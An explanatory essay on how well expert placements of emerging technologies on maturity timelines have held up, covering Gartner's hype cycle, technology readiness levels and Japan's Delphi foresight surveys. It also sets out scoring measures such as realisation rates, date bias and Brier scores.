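# How accurate are expert placements of emerging technologies on maturity timelines?

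## What does a maturity placement claim, and how is it checked?

A maturity placement is a judgement that a technology has reached a given stage of development, or will reach it by a given date. Research firms, engineers and panels of scientists publish these judgements, and companies, ministries and armed forces consult them when deciding what to buy, fund or leave for later. Maturity placement is a branch of technology forecasting, which *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a US National Research Council committee report, traces to the years after the Second World War, when the American government wanted to know which technologies would matter militarily. The best-known methods today are Gartner's hype cycle, the technology readiness level (TRL) and the Delphi survey. The hype cycle is a chart on which analysts place technologies along a curve of public expectation.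 A TRL is a rating from 1 to 9 that engineers give based on test results. In a Delphi survey, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously several times and may revise their answers after seeing the group's.

People who work on AI safety now need similar dates. They want to know when they will be able to rely on interpretability tools, which read what an AI model computes from its internal activity, and on agent attestation, which provides verifiable evidence of which AI agent is acting, what software it runs and on whose authority. Neither technique has much of a record yet, so the natural way to judge how far to trust a date is to check how accurate placements of older technologies have been. Those results need careful reading, because two studies can both report an "accuracy" but count different things.

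### One technology, three placements

Quantum computers are a good example. They store information in qubits, physical systems that can hold a blend of 0 and 1, and in principle could do certain calculations that ordinary machines cannot finish. In 2018 and 2019, both Gartner's analysts and a large panel of Japanese experts placed them on maturity timelines.

The American research and advisory firm Gartner introduced the hype cycle in 1995. The curve starts at a trigger, such as a breakthrough or a product launch, and rises to a Peak of Inflated Expectations. It then drops into a Trough of Disillusionment, climbs a Slope of Enlightenment and levels off at a Plateau of Productivity, where mainstream use begins. Analysts place each technology at a point on the curve and estimate its time to plateau as a range of years. The 2018 chart for emerging technologies had 35 entries, chosen from more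 than 2,000, and put quantum computing five to ten years from the plateau, according to the trade news site CIO Dive (2018). Quantum computing was in the first phase, Innovation Trigger, according to a summary on the Japanese business blog オルタナティブ・ブログ, *ガートナー「先進テクノロジのハイプ・サイクル2018」公表* (2018). Gartner (2018) said in its own release that quantum computing was among a group of technologies on track to reach the peak. Taken literally, the placement means that quantum computing will reach the plateau between 2023 and 2028.

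Gartner's analysts decide a technology's position by consensus. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, explained that in the early phases analysts rely more on the amount of hype than on the technology's perceived maturity, because they have little else to go on, and that they later rely mainly on performance and adoption figures. Gartner now lists surveys and conversations with technology suppliers and clients among its sources. Its *Hype Cycle for Workforce Transformation, 2025* (2025) presents the chart to managers at subscribing companies as an "objective map". The small print on the same page more accurately describes Gartner's publications as opinions that "should not be construed as statements of fact".

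Engineers use a different instrument, the technology readiness scale. A NASA researcher devised the first version in 1974 with seven levels, and the current one has nine. The *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, describes the levels and how to assess them. Level 1 stands for paper studies of a basic concept, around level 4 for laboratory demonstrations, level 6 for a system demonstrated in a relevant environment, and level 9 for a technology that has worked in actual operation. An assessment team first identifies the "critical technologies", the new or newly applied elements that the larger system needs to meet its requirements. It then rates each one using documents such as test reports. The ratings go to programme managers and to the officials above them who decide whether to fund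 the next phase. GAO wants a technology to reach at least level 6, and preferably 7, before it moves into product development.

A technology readiness level (TRL) applies to a technology in a particular use, and the number means little without that use. Quantum computing provides an example, though the levels given here are illustrative and not any agency's ratings. 蒲生 (2019), in *量子科学技術の将来展望*, a paper on the prospects of quantum technology, reported that the largest chips had gone from 9 qubits in 2017 to 72 a year later, that useful simulations would need between one million and 100 million qubits, and that nobody had yet shown an advantage over conventional computers. On that evidence, an assessor rating a quantum computer as a machine for designing drugs would probably have chosen level 3 or 4. The same 72-qubit chip would have rated far higher as an instrument for physicists to study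 qubits, because it was already working where they needed it.

RAND, a research corporation that advised the US Air Force, developed the Delphi survey to gather a group's knowledge without the effects of a meeting, where one forceful member can sway the others. Participants answer separately and anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and may then change their own. The organiser reports the median answer. Japan has the longest series of such surveys. Its government has polled experts about every five years since 1971, and the science ministry's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) now runs the surveys.

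For the eleventh round, in 2019, 74 specialists in seven committees wrote 702 "topics", short descriptions of technologies that might exist by 2050. According to NISTEP's preliminary report, *第11回科学技術予測調査 デルファイ調査結果速報* (2019), 6,697 people answered a web questionnaire in February and March, and 5,352 answered it again in May and June after seeing the first results. Respondents chose a time band rather than a specific year. The options were "already realised", by 2025, then five-year steps up to 2050, 2051 or later, "will not be realised", and "don't know". The government uses the results as background for its science and technology plans. Most respondents work in research. In the field that covers computing, 69% came from universities and 22% from companies and other organisations, so the people estimating when a product will arrive mostly know research better than the market.

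One topic described a gate-type quantum computer with several hundred coherent qubits. A gate-type computer runs a programme as a sequence of logical operations, and coherent qubits keep the fragile quantum state a calculation needs. The median answer from 103 people was 2033 for the technology working and 2035 for its use in society. 蒲生 gives quartiles of 2030 and 2042 for use in society, so the middle half of the answers spanned twelve years. Spans of eight to twelve years were normal across the quantum topics.

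Gartner's placement and the Japanese one look hard to reconcile. Gartner's band ends in 2028, while a quarter of the Japanese respondents expected the machine by 2030. Gartner's target is also harder to reach. Linden and Fenn put the start of the plateau at about 30% adoption among a technology's intended users, while the Japanese question was mainly about whether the machine would be available at all. Part of the gap may arise because Gartner's analysts placed "quantum computing" as a whole, which can include specialised machines that are easier to build, while the Japanese topic specified a type and size of machine. Judging which group was right requires first establishing which technology and which milestone each was dating.

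### A stage now, or a date later

Gartner's entry for quantum computing describes the technology's position in August 2018 ("Innovation Trigger") and makes a forecast about the 2020s ("five to ten years"). A sceptic can test the first claim immediately by giving an independent assessor the same evidence and comparing answers, but can't test the forecast until the years have passed. The National Research Council committee remarks that a forecaster cannot know beforehand that a forecast is accurate unless it states something already known.

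A hype cycle phase is an unusual stage claim because publicity drives the position early on. A correct placement at the trigger in 2018 is therefore better evidence about press coverage than about qubits. The position also depends on how the technology is used. Linden and Fenn noted that speech recognition could be on the Slope of Enlightenment for call centres and in the Trough of Disillusionment for desktop computers in the same year.

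A TRL describes only the stage of maturity a technology has reached. GAO says an assessment applies to one point in time and does not measure whether a programme can meet its schedule, cost or performance goals. Planners who infer a date from a TRL are also assuming how long technologies usually take to reach the remaining levels. The stage itself is less objective than a number from 1 to 9 suggests. GAO observes that scientists, programme managers and systems engineers view readiness differently, so their results vary.

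Delphi answers are dates, apart from the option "already realised".

Some forecasters would object to scoring the dates at all. The National Research Council committee argued that a forecast can succeed without being accurate if the decisions people make with its help turn out better than they would have otherwise. This is a fair standard for a ministry looking for neglected fields, but a poor one for someone who needs to know when a technology will arrive. It is also very hard to apply, because nobody sees what the ministry would have decided without the survey. Scoring dates is also complicated when a ministry funds a topic because experts rated it highly, since the survey has then helped bring about the outcome used to score it.

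### Working in a laboratory, or available in the world

The Japanese survey, which has the clearest definitions in this literature, asks for two dates per topic, one for technical realisation and one for social realisation. Technical realisation means that the technical conditions are in place, for instance because the technology reaches its intended performance. NISTEP also counts a topic as technically realised when the prospects of developing it become clear at the laboratory stage, or when scientists have explained the underlying principle or phenomenon. Social realisation means that people can obtain the technology as a product or service or, for some topics, that it has spread widely. For a topic that is not a technology, it means that a system of rules, an ethical norm or a social consensus exists.

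The first definition is lenient. Clear prospects in a laboratory correspond roughly to a TRL of 3 or 4, and a technology can reach that stage many years before anyone depends on it. The two questions also differ in geography, since NISTEP asked when a topic would be technically realised anywhere in the world and when it would then be socially realised in Japan. The two years between 2033 and 2035 for the quantum computer therefore include both the time from laboratory to product and the time a product takes to reach Japan.

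Respondents generally expected the second step to be short. The longest gap in the computing field was six years (2027 to 2033), for a topic in which ordinary people make at least 30% of their daily payments, by value, in cryptocurrency outside central bank control. Two topics close to AI safety had shorter gaps. The dates were 2028 and 2031 for ways of using trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that some forms of attestation rely on, and 2028 and 2030 for a theoretical explanation of why deep learning works as well as it does. It is not obvious what it would mean for a theory to become available in society, but 216 people answered the topic and NISTEP printed a median for it. For another topic in pure science, why the universe contains more matter than antimatter, NISTEP's *The 11th Science and Technology Foresight* (2019) gives 2033 for the explanation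 and leaves the social date blank, which seems better.

For a safety technique, the date of interest is when it becomes "ready to deploy", which here means reliable enough for a named use, under real conditions, that someone may depend on it. This requires much more than a promising laboratory result, but not wide adoption. A forecast of technical realisation will therefore be too early as an estimate of that date, and a forecast of 30% adoption will usually be too late.

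### The measures

The simplest score is the realisation rate, $R/N$, where $N$ is the number of developments the experts forecast and $R$ is the number that have happened by the time someone checks. It ignores the forecast year, so a technology forecast for 1985 that arrived in 2008 counts as a success in a check made in 2009. The figure of about 70% often quoted for the Japanese surveys is a realisation rate that includes partial successes. Yokoo (2011) reports in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* that the graders did not compare forecast years with actual ones, because they often could not determine the year a development happened.

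The on-time rate is stricter because it counts only the developments that happened by the forecast date, or within a margin that the checker states, such as three years either side. These two tests can give different results for the same forecast, since a development that arrives early passes the first and may fail the second. According to Yokoo, Japanese experts answering just before the announcement of Dolly the sheep in February 1997 expected the cloning of livestock from body cells in 2015. They were 18 years too pessimistic, but their forecast would still count as correct under the first test.

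To see errors of that sort the checker needs the date error. For each development $i$ it is the actual year minus the forecast year, $e_i = a_i - f_i$, so that a positive number means the technology came late. Averages of $e_i$ over many forecasts give the mean date error, or bias:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i$$

A panel with a bias of +4 is four years too optimistic on average, and a reader can correct for that by adding four years to its dates. This kind of correction doesn't reduce the spread of the errors, which is usually measured by the standard deviation. A panel that places one technology six years too early and another six years too late has a bias of zero but is of little use to someone with a deadline.

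Many placements are ranges, which can be checked by their coverage, the share of actual dates that fall inside the stated interval. About half of the actual dates should fall inside a forecaster's 50% intervals. If only 20% do, the intervals were too narrow, even if their midpoints were sensible.

Checking coverage requires a stated probability, and the common instruments do not supply one. Gartner does not say how often a technology marked "five to ten years" should arrive in that time. Delphi quartiles measure disagreement among experts, who can agree closely on a year and all be wrong, so treating the interval from 2030 to 2042 as a 50% forecast for the quantum computer adds an assumption. The Delphi method also narrows the range by design. Between rounds, respondents see where the majority stands and some of them move towards it, so the second-round range is tighter even though nobody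 has learned anything new about the technology. Yokoo counts the loss of far-sighted minority views as a weakness of the surveys and gives cloning as the typical case.

When a forecaster does state a probability, the usual score is the one that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. In its common form for yes-or-no events it is

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

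where $p_i$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, certainty that is always wrong scores 1, and a forecaster who says 50% every time gets 0.25 whatever happens. The square punishes misplaced confidence: saying 90% about something that fails to happen costs 0.81, and saying 60% costs 0.36.

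### One set of outcomes, three scores

The definition of success matters more than the choice of measure. In an invented example, an analyst places ten technologies "two to five years" from use. Five years later, three are in use, three are partly in use (such as on sale for one narrow purpose), and four are not in use. By then, the analyst had dropped two of those four from the list.

| Scoring rule | Successes | Technologies counted | Success rate | Brier score, reading the placement as 80% |
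|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only full use counts | 3 | 10 | 30% | 0.46 |
| Partial use counts too | 6 | 10 | 60% | 0.28 |
| Partial use counts, dropped entries left out | 6 | 8 | 75% | 0.19 |

Every row uses the same facts. The analyst gave no probability, so the checker had to assume one to fill in the Brier column. The table takes "two to five years" to mean an 80% chance of use within five years. On that assumption, the analyst scores worse under the first two rules than someone who always says 50%, and better under the third. If the checker had taken the phrase to mean a 50% chance, the score would be 0.25 under all three rules.

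Other scoring rules give different rates. Counting partial use as half a success gives 4.5 out of 10, or 45%. Excluding the dropped entries and counting only full use gives three out of eight, just under 38%. The "two to five years" band also has a lower limit, so if one of the three successes had arrived after a single year, the strict on-time rate would be 20%. Chance also affects the rate in a sample of only ten technologies. If each had an independent 30% chance of reaching full use, the sample's rate would typically differ from 30% by about 14 percentage points in either direction.

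### Where the choices come from

Much of the difficulty in checking a forecast comes from its wording. The Japanese cryptocurrency topic is easy to grade because it names a share of payments that a statistician could measure. Another topic in the same survey, with a median date of 2035, is society reaching agreement on the relationship between humans and machines, which no statistic could settle. Technical topics can be just as ambiguous. Companies have built gate-type chips with more than four hundred qubits, but errors still accumulate as a calculation runs. One physicist could say these chips satisfy "several hundred qubits that stay coherent" because the qubits exist and hold their state for a while. Another could say the phrase plainly meant a computer that can finish a useful calculation. Gartner's plateau has a milder form of the same problem. In Linden and Fenn's version, about 30%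 of the target audience "has adopted or is adopting" the technology, and the analyst decides who belongs to that audience.

Graders use partial credit to deal with vaguely worded topics. The panels that assessed the old Japanese topics graded them as fully, partially or not realised. According to Yokoo, they used the middle grade both when only some of a topic's content had come about and when the answer depended on one's point of view. *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), a study by the Japanese research institute 未来工学研究所, reports that 21% of topics in the second survey, from 1977, were fully realised by 1994 and a further 63% partly. The realisation rate is therefore 21% or 84%, depending on whether partial realisations count. Partial credit is defensible, since a forecast that came three-quarters true was no failure. But a published rate should give the two numbers separately, because if only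 the sum is given, most of it may be partial.

In the Japanese case, the graders were twelve expert panels that NISTEP had convened for the ninth survey, people from the same community as the original respondents. The argument for using specialists is that outsiders could not judge most topics. But specialists may grade generously, because they tend to know of some prototype that fits the description and have an interest in their field appearing to deliver. The procedure has since become more careful. 未来工学研究所's *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023) describes a later check on topics from the 1990s, which consisted of a first grading, a search of open sources for evidence, a questionnaire to experts on topics that nobody could assess objectively, and a final round of meetings. The search covered the topics that the first grading had marked as realised or partly realised, so it guards well against generous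 grades but does less to catch harsh ones, where a grader has overlooked something that already exists.

Entries that disappear from a list are a particular problem with the hype cycle, which Gartner's analysts redraw every year from a much larger pool of technologies. A checker who counts only the technologies that stayed on the chart until they reached the plateau leaves out the failures. But a missing entry is not always a failure. Linden and Fenn list several reasons a technology may leave the chart. A rival may make it obsolete before it reaches the plateau, as happened to VoxML, an early language for voice applications. It may split into several technologies with new names. Or it may become embedded, meaning that its function survives inside other products but its name falls out of use, as with push technology, which sends users information without waiting for a request. If both dropped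 entries in the invented case had become embedded, they would be successes, and the lenient rate would be eight out of ten. A checker has to trace each missing entry by hand, which is slower than leaving them all out.

Technologies that have not yet arrived distort measurements of forecast accuracy. Suppose a panel dated twenty technologies to 2035 and someone checks in 2026. Any that have arrived are early, so if the checker averages the date errors of those alone, the panel looks far too pessimistic. After 2035 the bias reverses. Technologies that are still missing have no arrival year and drop out of the average, although they are the latest of all, so the average understates how late the technologies were. The checker can restrict the study to forecasts whose dates are well in the past, but that means judging experts on technologies from decades ago. Alternatively, the checker can count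 each missing technology as "at least so many years late" and use the statistical methods that medical researchers apply to patients who are still alive when a trial ends.

Experts who repeat a survey every five years can push a date back each time it comes near, as the Japanese panels did with drugs to stop cancer from spreading. Someone who checks only the newest date will miss this. Opinions in these surveys can also shift quickly with events. The science journalist 小岩井 (2026) notes that the importance score of a portable infection sensor rose from 1.00 in 2019 to 1.44 in a 2021 follow-up, during the pandemic. NISTEP published the results of its twelfth survey in March 2026, but for quantum computers the forecast to grade is still the one from 2019, with its median of 2035. Gartner's band from 2018 can be checked sooner, in 2028.

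## Did Gartner's hype cycle placements come true?

A hype cycle entry predicts both that a technology will follow the curve and how long it will take to reach the plateau. Either prediction can fail without the other. A technology may reach mainstream use within the predicted time without going through a trough, or fall into the trough as predicted and stay there. Most people who have checked old charts tested the curve, so there is much less evidence on the timing.

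### Do technologies follow the curve?

According to David Gerard, a system administrator who writes critically about blockchain, Howard Fosdick drew the original hype cycle graph for a 1992 trade magazine article. Fosdick wanted to show that publicity for an innovation peaks well before the innovation is useful to a company's IT department, and admits that he never quantified the observation. Jackie Fenn of Gartner adapted the graph in 1995. By 2003 Linden and Fenn were telling clients to expect that most technologies "will inevitably progress through the pattern of overenthusiasm and disillusionment", reasoning that people react to different technologies in much the same way.

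Craig Armour, a technology consultant, makes a similar argument in *More than the Hype*, a 2017 essay that likens the curve to the Kübler-Ross model of how people respond to upheaval and to Tuckman's model of how teams develop. Although people sometimes cite the essay as an analysis of Gartner's record, Armour tracks no technologies and counts no outcomes. His comparisons may explain why the curve feels familiar, but they are not evidence that technologies follow it.

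There is a better reason to doubt that one curve could fit most technologies. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, identify two older ideas underneath it: a burst of expectation that rises and dies away, and the S-shaped curve along which a technology's performance improves. One way to write the combination is

$$V(t) = h(t) + m(t)$$

where $V$ is the height of Gartner's curve at time $t$, $h$ is the attention a technology gets for being new, and $m$ is the regard it earns by working. $V$ falls only while $-h'(t) > m'(t)$, that is, while novelty is wearing off faster than the technology is proving itself. If the product gets good quickly, there is no trough. If it never gets good, $V$ drops and does not recover. Gartner's shape is the middle case, in which the technology matures some time after the publicity has faded. Nothing in the model says how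 common that case is, which is a matter for counting.

*Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, 2024) used Gartner's placements and its own calculations to trace breakthrough technologies over time. It estimated that perhaps a fifth went from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption, and that six in ten of those that fell into the trough do not rise again.

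If rising again means reaching widespread adoption, the fifth of all technologies that completed the cycle are the same ones as the four in ten of those in the trough that climbed out. So about half of all the technologies fell into the trough (0.2 divided by 0.4), and roughly three in ten fell in and stayed. The other half never had the full boom and bust. The Economist names cloud computing, solar power and social media as technologies that spread without one, and Web3, carbon nanotubes and 3D printers in every home as booms that did not come back. Some of the six in ten that stayed in the trough may only be slow to recover, so that estimate probably overstates how many fail.

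The article used these numbers to argue that nobody should assume AI would recover from that summer's fall in share prices. AI did fine, and by late 2026 more than a billion people were using it. One success hardly refutes a rate of one in five, but such a rate is little help in predicting what will happen to a single technology with so much money behind it.

The academic tests are narrower and more careful about method. Steinert and Leifer examined how Gartner's analysts had treated the 46 technologies on its hype cycles for the energy and utility sector from 2003 to 2009. They then compared the placements of three technologies with counts of news articles and search requests that did not come from Gartner. The three were tidal power, photovoltaic generation and integrated gasification combined cycle, which turns coal into gas before burning it. They concluded that they "must strongly criticize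 the existing approach", and proposed that Gartner base the curve on a mathematical model so that its analysts could measure positions instead of agreeing on them.

Three technologies is a small sample, and energy technologies are slow to mature. News and search counts measure attention, which drives Gartner's placements mainly in the early phases. A mismatch on the rise to the peak therefore counts against the method more than one on the Slope of Enlightenment, where adoption is supposed to matter more. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) later looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and again reported "incongruences" with what Gartner publishes. Their paper extends the evidence beyond one sector, but the two papers share an author, so they are not fully independent.

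Kaivo-oja (2020) analysed 151 emerging technologies and found that most pass through all five phases before winning wide acceptance, according to the literature review in *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025). This contradicts The Economist's figure of one fifth. The source of the positions probably matters a good deal in such studies. Gartner's chart can only place technologies on the curve, so if a study treats those placements as observations, curve-following is partly built into its data. Tests that measure attention separately avoid this problem and deserve more weight, even Steinert and Leifer's, which covered only three cases.

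### Mullany's review of twenty years of charts

The most-cited check on Gartner's placements is *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) by Michael Mullany, an investor at the venture capital firm Icon Ventures who had spent twenty years marketing software. He wrote it using Gartner's annual charts for emerging technologies, after looking for a retrospective and finding nothing useful.

Mullany counted more than 200 technologies on those charts, more than 50 of which appeared in only one year. He judged that only a handful were identified early and then moved even somewhat predictably from one end of the curve to the other. The four he named, about 2% of the total, were cloud computing, 3D printing, natural-language search and electronic ink, the display technology in e-readers. His firm, Icon Ventures, wrote that Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well."

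Mullany's 2% is the share of technologies that could be followed along the whole curve on Gartner's charts. It does not measure how many reached mainstream use, or how many did so on time. A technology that Gartner listed once as "two to five years" from mainstream use and then dropped would be missing from the 2% even if it reached it in four years, as predicted.

The single-year entries are the main obstacle to getting a better number. They make up about a quarter of all the technologies, so counting them all as successes rather than failures can raise the success rate by up to 25 percentage points, with every other judgment unchanged. Some of these fifty technologies surely died out, while others probably changed their names or merged into something larger.

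Mullany also found that the charts often missed important technologies. According to a summary on the ipSpace.net blog, *Worth Reading* (2020), his conclusions include that some major technologies went unnoticed even as they were becoming mainstream, and that others made progress when nobody was looking. For example, Gerard points out that the smartphone first appeared on the charts in 2006, already on the Slope of Enlightenment, with no earlier peak. That stage was reasonable, since office workers were already carrying BlackBerrys, but the placement came very late as a warning. No scoring rule applied to the charts' entries will catch this kind of error, because a missing technology has no placement to score.

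Mullany eventually concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle", as quoted by Gerard. He thinks it seems to because people remember past predictions as better than they were, and because they remember the technologies that succeeded, which are still all around them.

### How far to trust the informal counts

The Economist extended Mullany's work, but the two counts disagree about some technologies. Mullany treats cloud computing as one of the few that went through the cycle more or less as drawn, while The Economist describes its rise as "a pretty straight line" that skipped both the boom and the crash. Mullany counts 3D printing as a success, while The Economist lists the home 3D printer among the things that never came back. They could both be right about 3D printing, since factories bought the machines and households mostly did not. But their disagreement about cloud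 computing suggests that the difference between 2% and 20% is at least partly a difference in judgement.

Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told The Economist that Gartner's placement data are "vibe-based" and so hard to say anything definitive about. Retrospective classifications by one investor or a few journalists have a similar weakness. The usual remedy is to have several graders sort the technologies separately and report how often they agree, which neither Mullany nor The Economist did.

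Later figures are even less reliable. Dahlen (2025), in *The Peak of Inflated Expectations is not the finish line*, writes that only 31% of technologies at the peak ever reach mainstream adoption, and that those take more than seven years on average. The post gives no data or method. The 31% is close to The Economist's four in ten, but it doesn't confirm that figure because we don't know which technologies Dahlen counted.

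The counts also cover a small part of Gartner's work. Gartner's 2010 press release, which Hypergrid Business (2010) reposted, describes ratings of 1,800 technologies in 75 hype cycle reports. Mullany's 200 came from two decades of a single chart, the one Gartner gives to the press, which its analysts fill with novel technologies. More ordinary technologies on specialist charts, such as new payroll software, may well have behaved more predictably, because they have fewer basic problems to overcome and attract less publicity to distort their positions. But the only specialist charts in these tests, Steinert and Leifer's energy charts, did poorly.

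### Following technologies from chart to chart

Speech recognition has one of the longest traceable records. It was on the first chart in 1995, and Mullany includes it among the technologies that looked "almost baked" but needed decades longer. By 2003 Linden and Fenn had classed it as a "long-fuse" technology, one that takes one or two decades to cross the whole curve. WHYY's *Believe the hype* reports that it was the only technology on the Plateau of Productivity on a mid-2010s chart.

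Speech recognition took about twenty years to go from its first chart to the plateau. Its 1995 position was far too optimistic. The 2003 time-to-plateau estimate was about right, but by then the analysts had eight more years of evidence that progress was slow. Gartner's analysts also decide when a technology has reached the plateau. Few people would dispute their decision here, since phones were taking dictation by then, but outsiders would have little to check it against for a technology sold only to hospitals or banks.

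By contrast, Gartner still had quantum computing in the opening phase in 2018, 15 years after Linden and Fenn listed it as another long-fuse technology because it depended on advances in basic science. If the forecast period began in 2003, their slowest class would have put quantum computing on the plateau by 2023 at the latest, but in 2018 Gartner expected it to get there between 2023 and 2028. An analyst could object that the period had not begun in 2003 because quantum computing had not yet had its trigger. But the charts give no rule for when the period begins, so an analyst can always move the start.

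Generative AI, software that produces text, images or code, is the most useful case because it is recent and its outcome is visible. It first appeared on the emerging technologies chart in 2020, according to BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024). Goldman (2024) recalls in *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal* that the flood of pitches using the phrase began in the summer of 2022, so Gartner listed it early. In August 2023 Gartner placed it at the Peak of Inflated Expectations and expected it to deliver transformational benefit in two to five years, between August 2025 and August 2028. A year later Gartner (2024) placed it past the peak.

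Whether the 2023 label was right depends on who counts as the target audience. US Census Bureau figures quoted by The Economist in August 2024 showed that only about 5% of American companies used AI to produce goods and services, so generative AI was far from the 30% adoption at which Linden and Fenn start the plateau. But more than a billion individuals were using AI by late 2026. In any ordinary sense of the word, the technology became "mainstream" within the predicted period or shortly before it, so this label looks like a success.

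The 2024 phase placement has held up less well. Gartner's separate AI report that June said that investment in generative AI "has yet to deliver its anticipated business value", as 404 Media reported, and the next phase on the curve was the trough. Linden and Fenn's 2003 diagram puts adoption in the trough at under 5%, which roughly matches the Census figure but badly misdescribes a product that hundreds of millions of people were already trying. The 2003 report did describe "fast-runners", technologies that people adopt before the hype peaks, but assumed they would slip through "without much fanfare". Generative AI had both fast adoption and fanfare. Gartner's 2024 release also expected the development of AI agents, programmes that carry out tasks on their own, to be "a gradual process". That prediction has no date, so it cannot be scored, but it looks too cautious given that agents can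 do a day's programming work two years later.

Other technologies are harder to follow because their names change or vanish. Big data, the mining of very large collections of information, was sliding towards the trough on the 2014 chart, as Pew Research Center described it, but was missing in 2015. Gartner explained that big data had become part of many other hype cycles. That is plausible, but readers who had planned around its 2014 position could not tell from the chart whether that position had been right. Machine learning's name disappeared and later returned. Linden and Fenn wrote in 2003 that it had merged with statistical regression in the 1990s to become data mining. In 2016 it was back under its own name and, in the words of Gartner's Mike Walker to Fortune (2016), "now at peak hype". Someone checking the placements could therefore judge machine learning very slow by starting its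 record in the 1990s, or fast by starting in the mid-2010s.

Linden and Fenn had labels for some of these troublesome cases. They classed artificial intelligence and intelligent agents as "phoenix" technologies, which go repeatedly through enthusiasm and disillusionment. They classed video on demand as a "ghost", a technology that basically works but has too little demand, yet it became an ordinary way to watch films within about ten years. They allowed for this by saying that a ghost may either become obsolete or re-emerge. That is a sensible description of what can happen to a technology, but almost any outcome would fit it as a forecast.

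### A guide to investment or a dated forecast?

A defender of Gartner could answer all of this by saying that the chart is meant to help managers think about risk, so judging it by the accuracy of its dates misses the point. Much of what Gartner publishes supports this reading. It says that the hype cycles help clients "reduce the risk" of their technology investments and asks them to consider their own appetite for risk before moving early. It also warns that some technologies "fall off along the way", and in 2003 Linden and Fenn were already listing ways this could happen. Gerard is therefore a little unfair in treating Gartner's 2018 category "obsolete before plateau" as a late admission that technologies can fail.

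But Gartner also markets the chart for its timing information. It tells clients on one page that they will "know what to invest in — and when", and on another it offers a view of how a technology "will evolve over time". Its 2025 explainer describes a framework for "predicting their trajectory and impact". Perri (2022), in *What's New in the 2022 Gartner Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies*, wrote on Gartner's site that the 25 listed technologies would greatly affect business and society over the next two to ten years. Armour, a consultant who likes the chart, reads it as a guide to how long a technology will take to mature. Since Gartner prints a range of years beside each technology and Armour treats that range as a forecast, it is fair to score it as one.

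The hype cycle can also be judged as investment advice. Gartner says the chart helps companies avoid adopting too early and "giving up too soon". The second piece of advice matters most in the trough, when a company has a disappointing product and must decide whether to persist. If six in ten technologies in the trough do not recover, the phase alone is a poor reason to persist, and the company needs to know whether its own technology is likely to recover. Gerard finds a better test in Fosdick's original article, which was to look for users who can say from real experience that the technology worked for them. Showing that the charts improve decisions would require comparing companies that followed them with similar companies that did not, and none of the studies above does this.

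Gartner's general estimates of how long technologies take to cross the curve vary too much to help a client interpret a label. Linden and Fenn gave "normal" technologies five to eight years. Mark Raskino, Fenn's co-author on a book about the hype cycle, told The Irish Times that cycles last anywhere from 10 to 30 years, and that customer relationship management software took about 20. Gartner's current page gives "between three and five years" as common. Perhaps technologies have sped up, or the three estimates cover different mixtures of technologies. A manager who used the newest figure as a base rate would expect a technology to arrive several times sooner than one who used Raskino's.

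Neither Gartner nor anyone else has published a full scored record of the labels, so the share of "two to five years" placements that came true on time is unknown. The available evidence shows that appearing on the chart is a weak sign that a technology will ever reach mainstream use, and that being in the trough does not mean it will recover. Gartner's analysts got the date roughly right for generative AI, but that is the kind of memorable success Mullany warned about, and it is little evidence of how accurate the hundreds of labels nobody has revisited were.

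Someone could build a proper record of Gartner's accuracy, because Gartner has the old charts and Dedehayir and Steinert have already worked with its databases. They would take every label from, for example, 2005 to 2015, ask people outside Gartner to establish when each technology reached 30% of a stated audience, and trace every entry that disappeared from the charts. This would give on-time rates for the "less than two years", "two to five" and "five to ten" bands. The "more than ten years" band would still be nearly impossible to get wrong, because only an early arrival can contradict it.

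## Do technology readiness levels predict when a technology will be usable?

Researchers have checked readiness levels more thoroughly than Gartner's labels, because the organisations that use readiness levels also keep schedules and budgets. Nearly all the evidence comes from American aircraft, spacecraft and weapons. A level doesn't specify a date, so some researchers have tested whether projects that begin with immature technology run late. Others have measured how long technologies took to move from one level to the next, which planners need to know to turn a level into a date. Both kinds of study depend on the levels being assigned correctly.

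### Who assigns the level

A technology's developers and the managers of the programme that needs it know it best, but they also benefit from a high rating. GAO's 2020 assessment guide accepts self-assessment for day-to-day management, but recommends the full procedure before a major commitment of money. US law is stricter for the largest defence programmes, which cannot enter full development until an official certifies, after an independent review, that their technology has worked in a relevant environment (level 6). Self-assessment can also be combined with independent review, as in 2019, when two contractors rated their own prototypes of a radar-jamming pod and a separate Navy team then checked the ratings.

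A draft GAO guide called for independent review teams and credible, verified information, according to Nextgov's *GAO Guide Helps Agencies Tell When Emerging Tech is Primetime Ready* (2016). One aim was to stop managers "unknowingly accepting or being forced to accept immature technologies". The draft also had a section on how an organisation's experience, culture and bias can affect its ratings.

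The pressure to rate technologies generously comes partly from budgets. GAO's *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999) reported that the Pentagon's research organisations usually had money to develop a technology only to level 5. To get funds for the next stage, developers had to move it into a weapon programme. A programme manager who asked for an extra year to mature it could lose the next phase's funding. GAO gave these as reasons programmes accepted immature technology, but the same pressures give people just as much reason to overstate its maturity.

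Metcalf, Schendt and Vera (2022), in *Using Technology Readiness Levels to Predict the Future of Nuclear Weapons*, studied ratings at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads. They first tried manufacturing readiness levels, a related scale that rates how ready a factory is to make a component, and could not understand why components with high ratings kept having production problems. The production sites told them that they often tied ratings to programme milestones, whether or not they could make the component. Because these ratings reflected the schedule, they could not be used to predict it. The agency also found that its contractors had managed technology readiness levels inconsistently, and has since introduced a stricter procedure.

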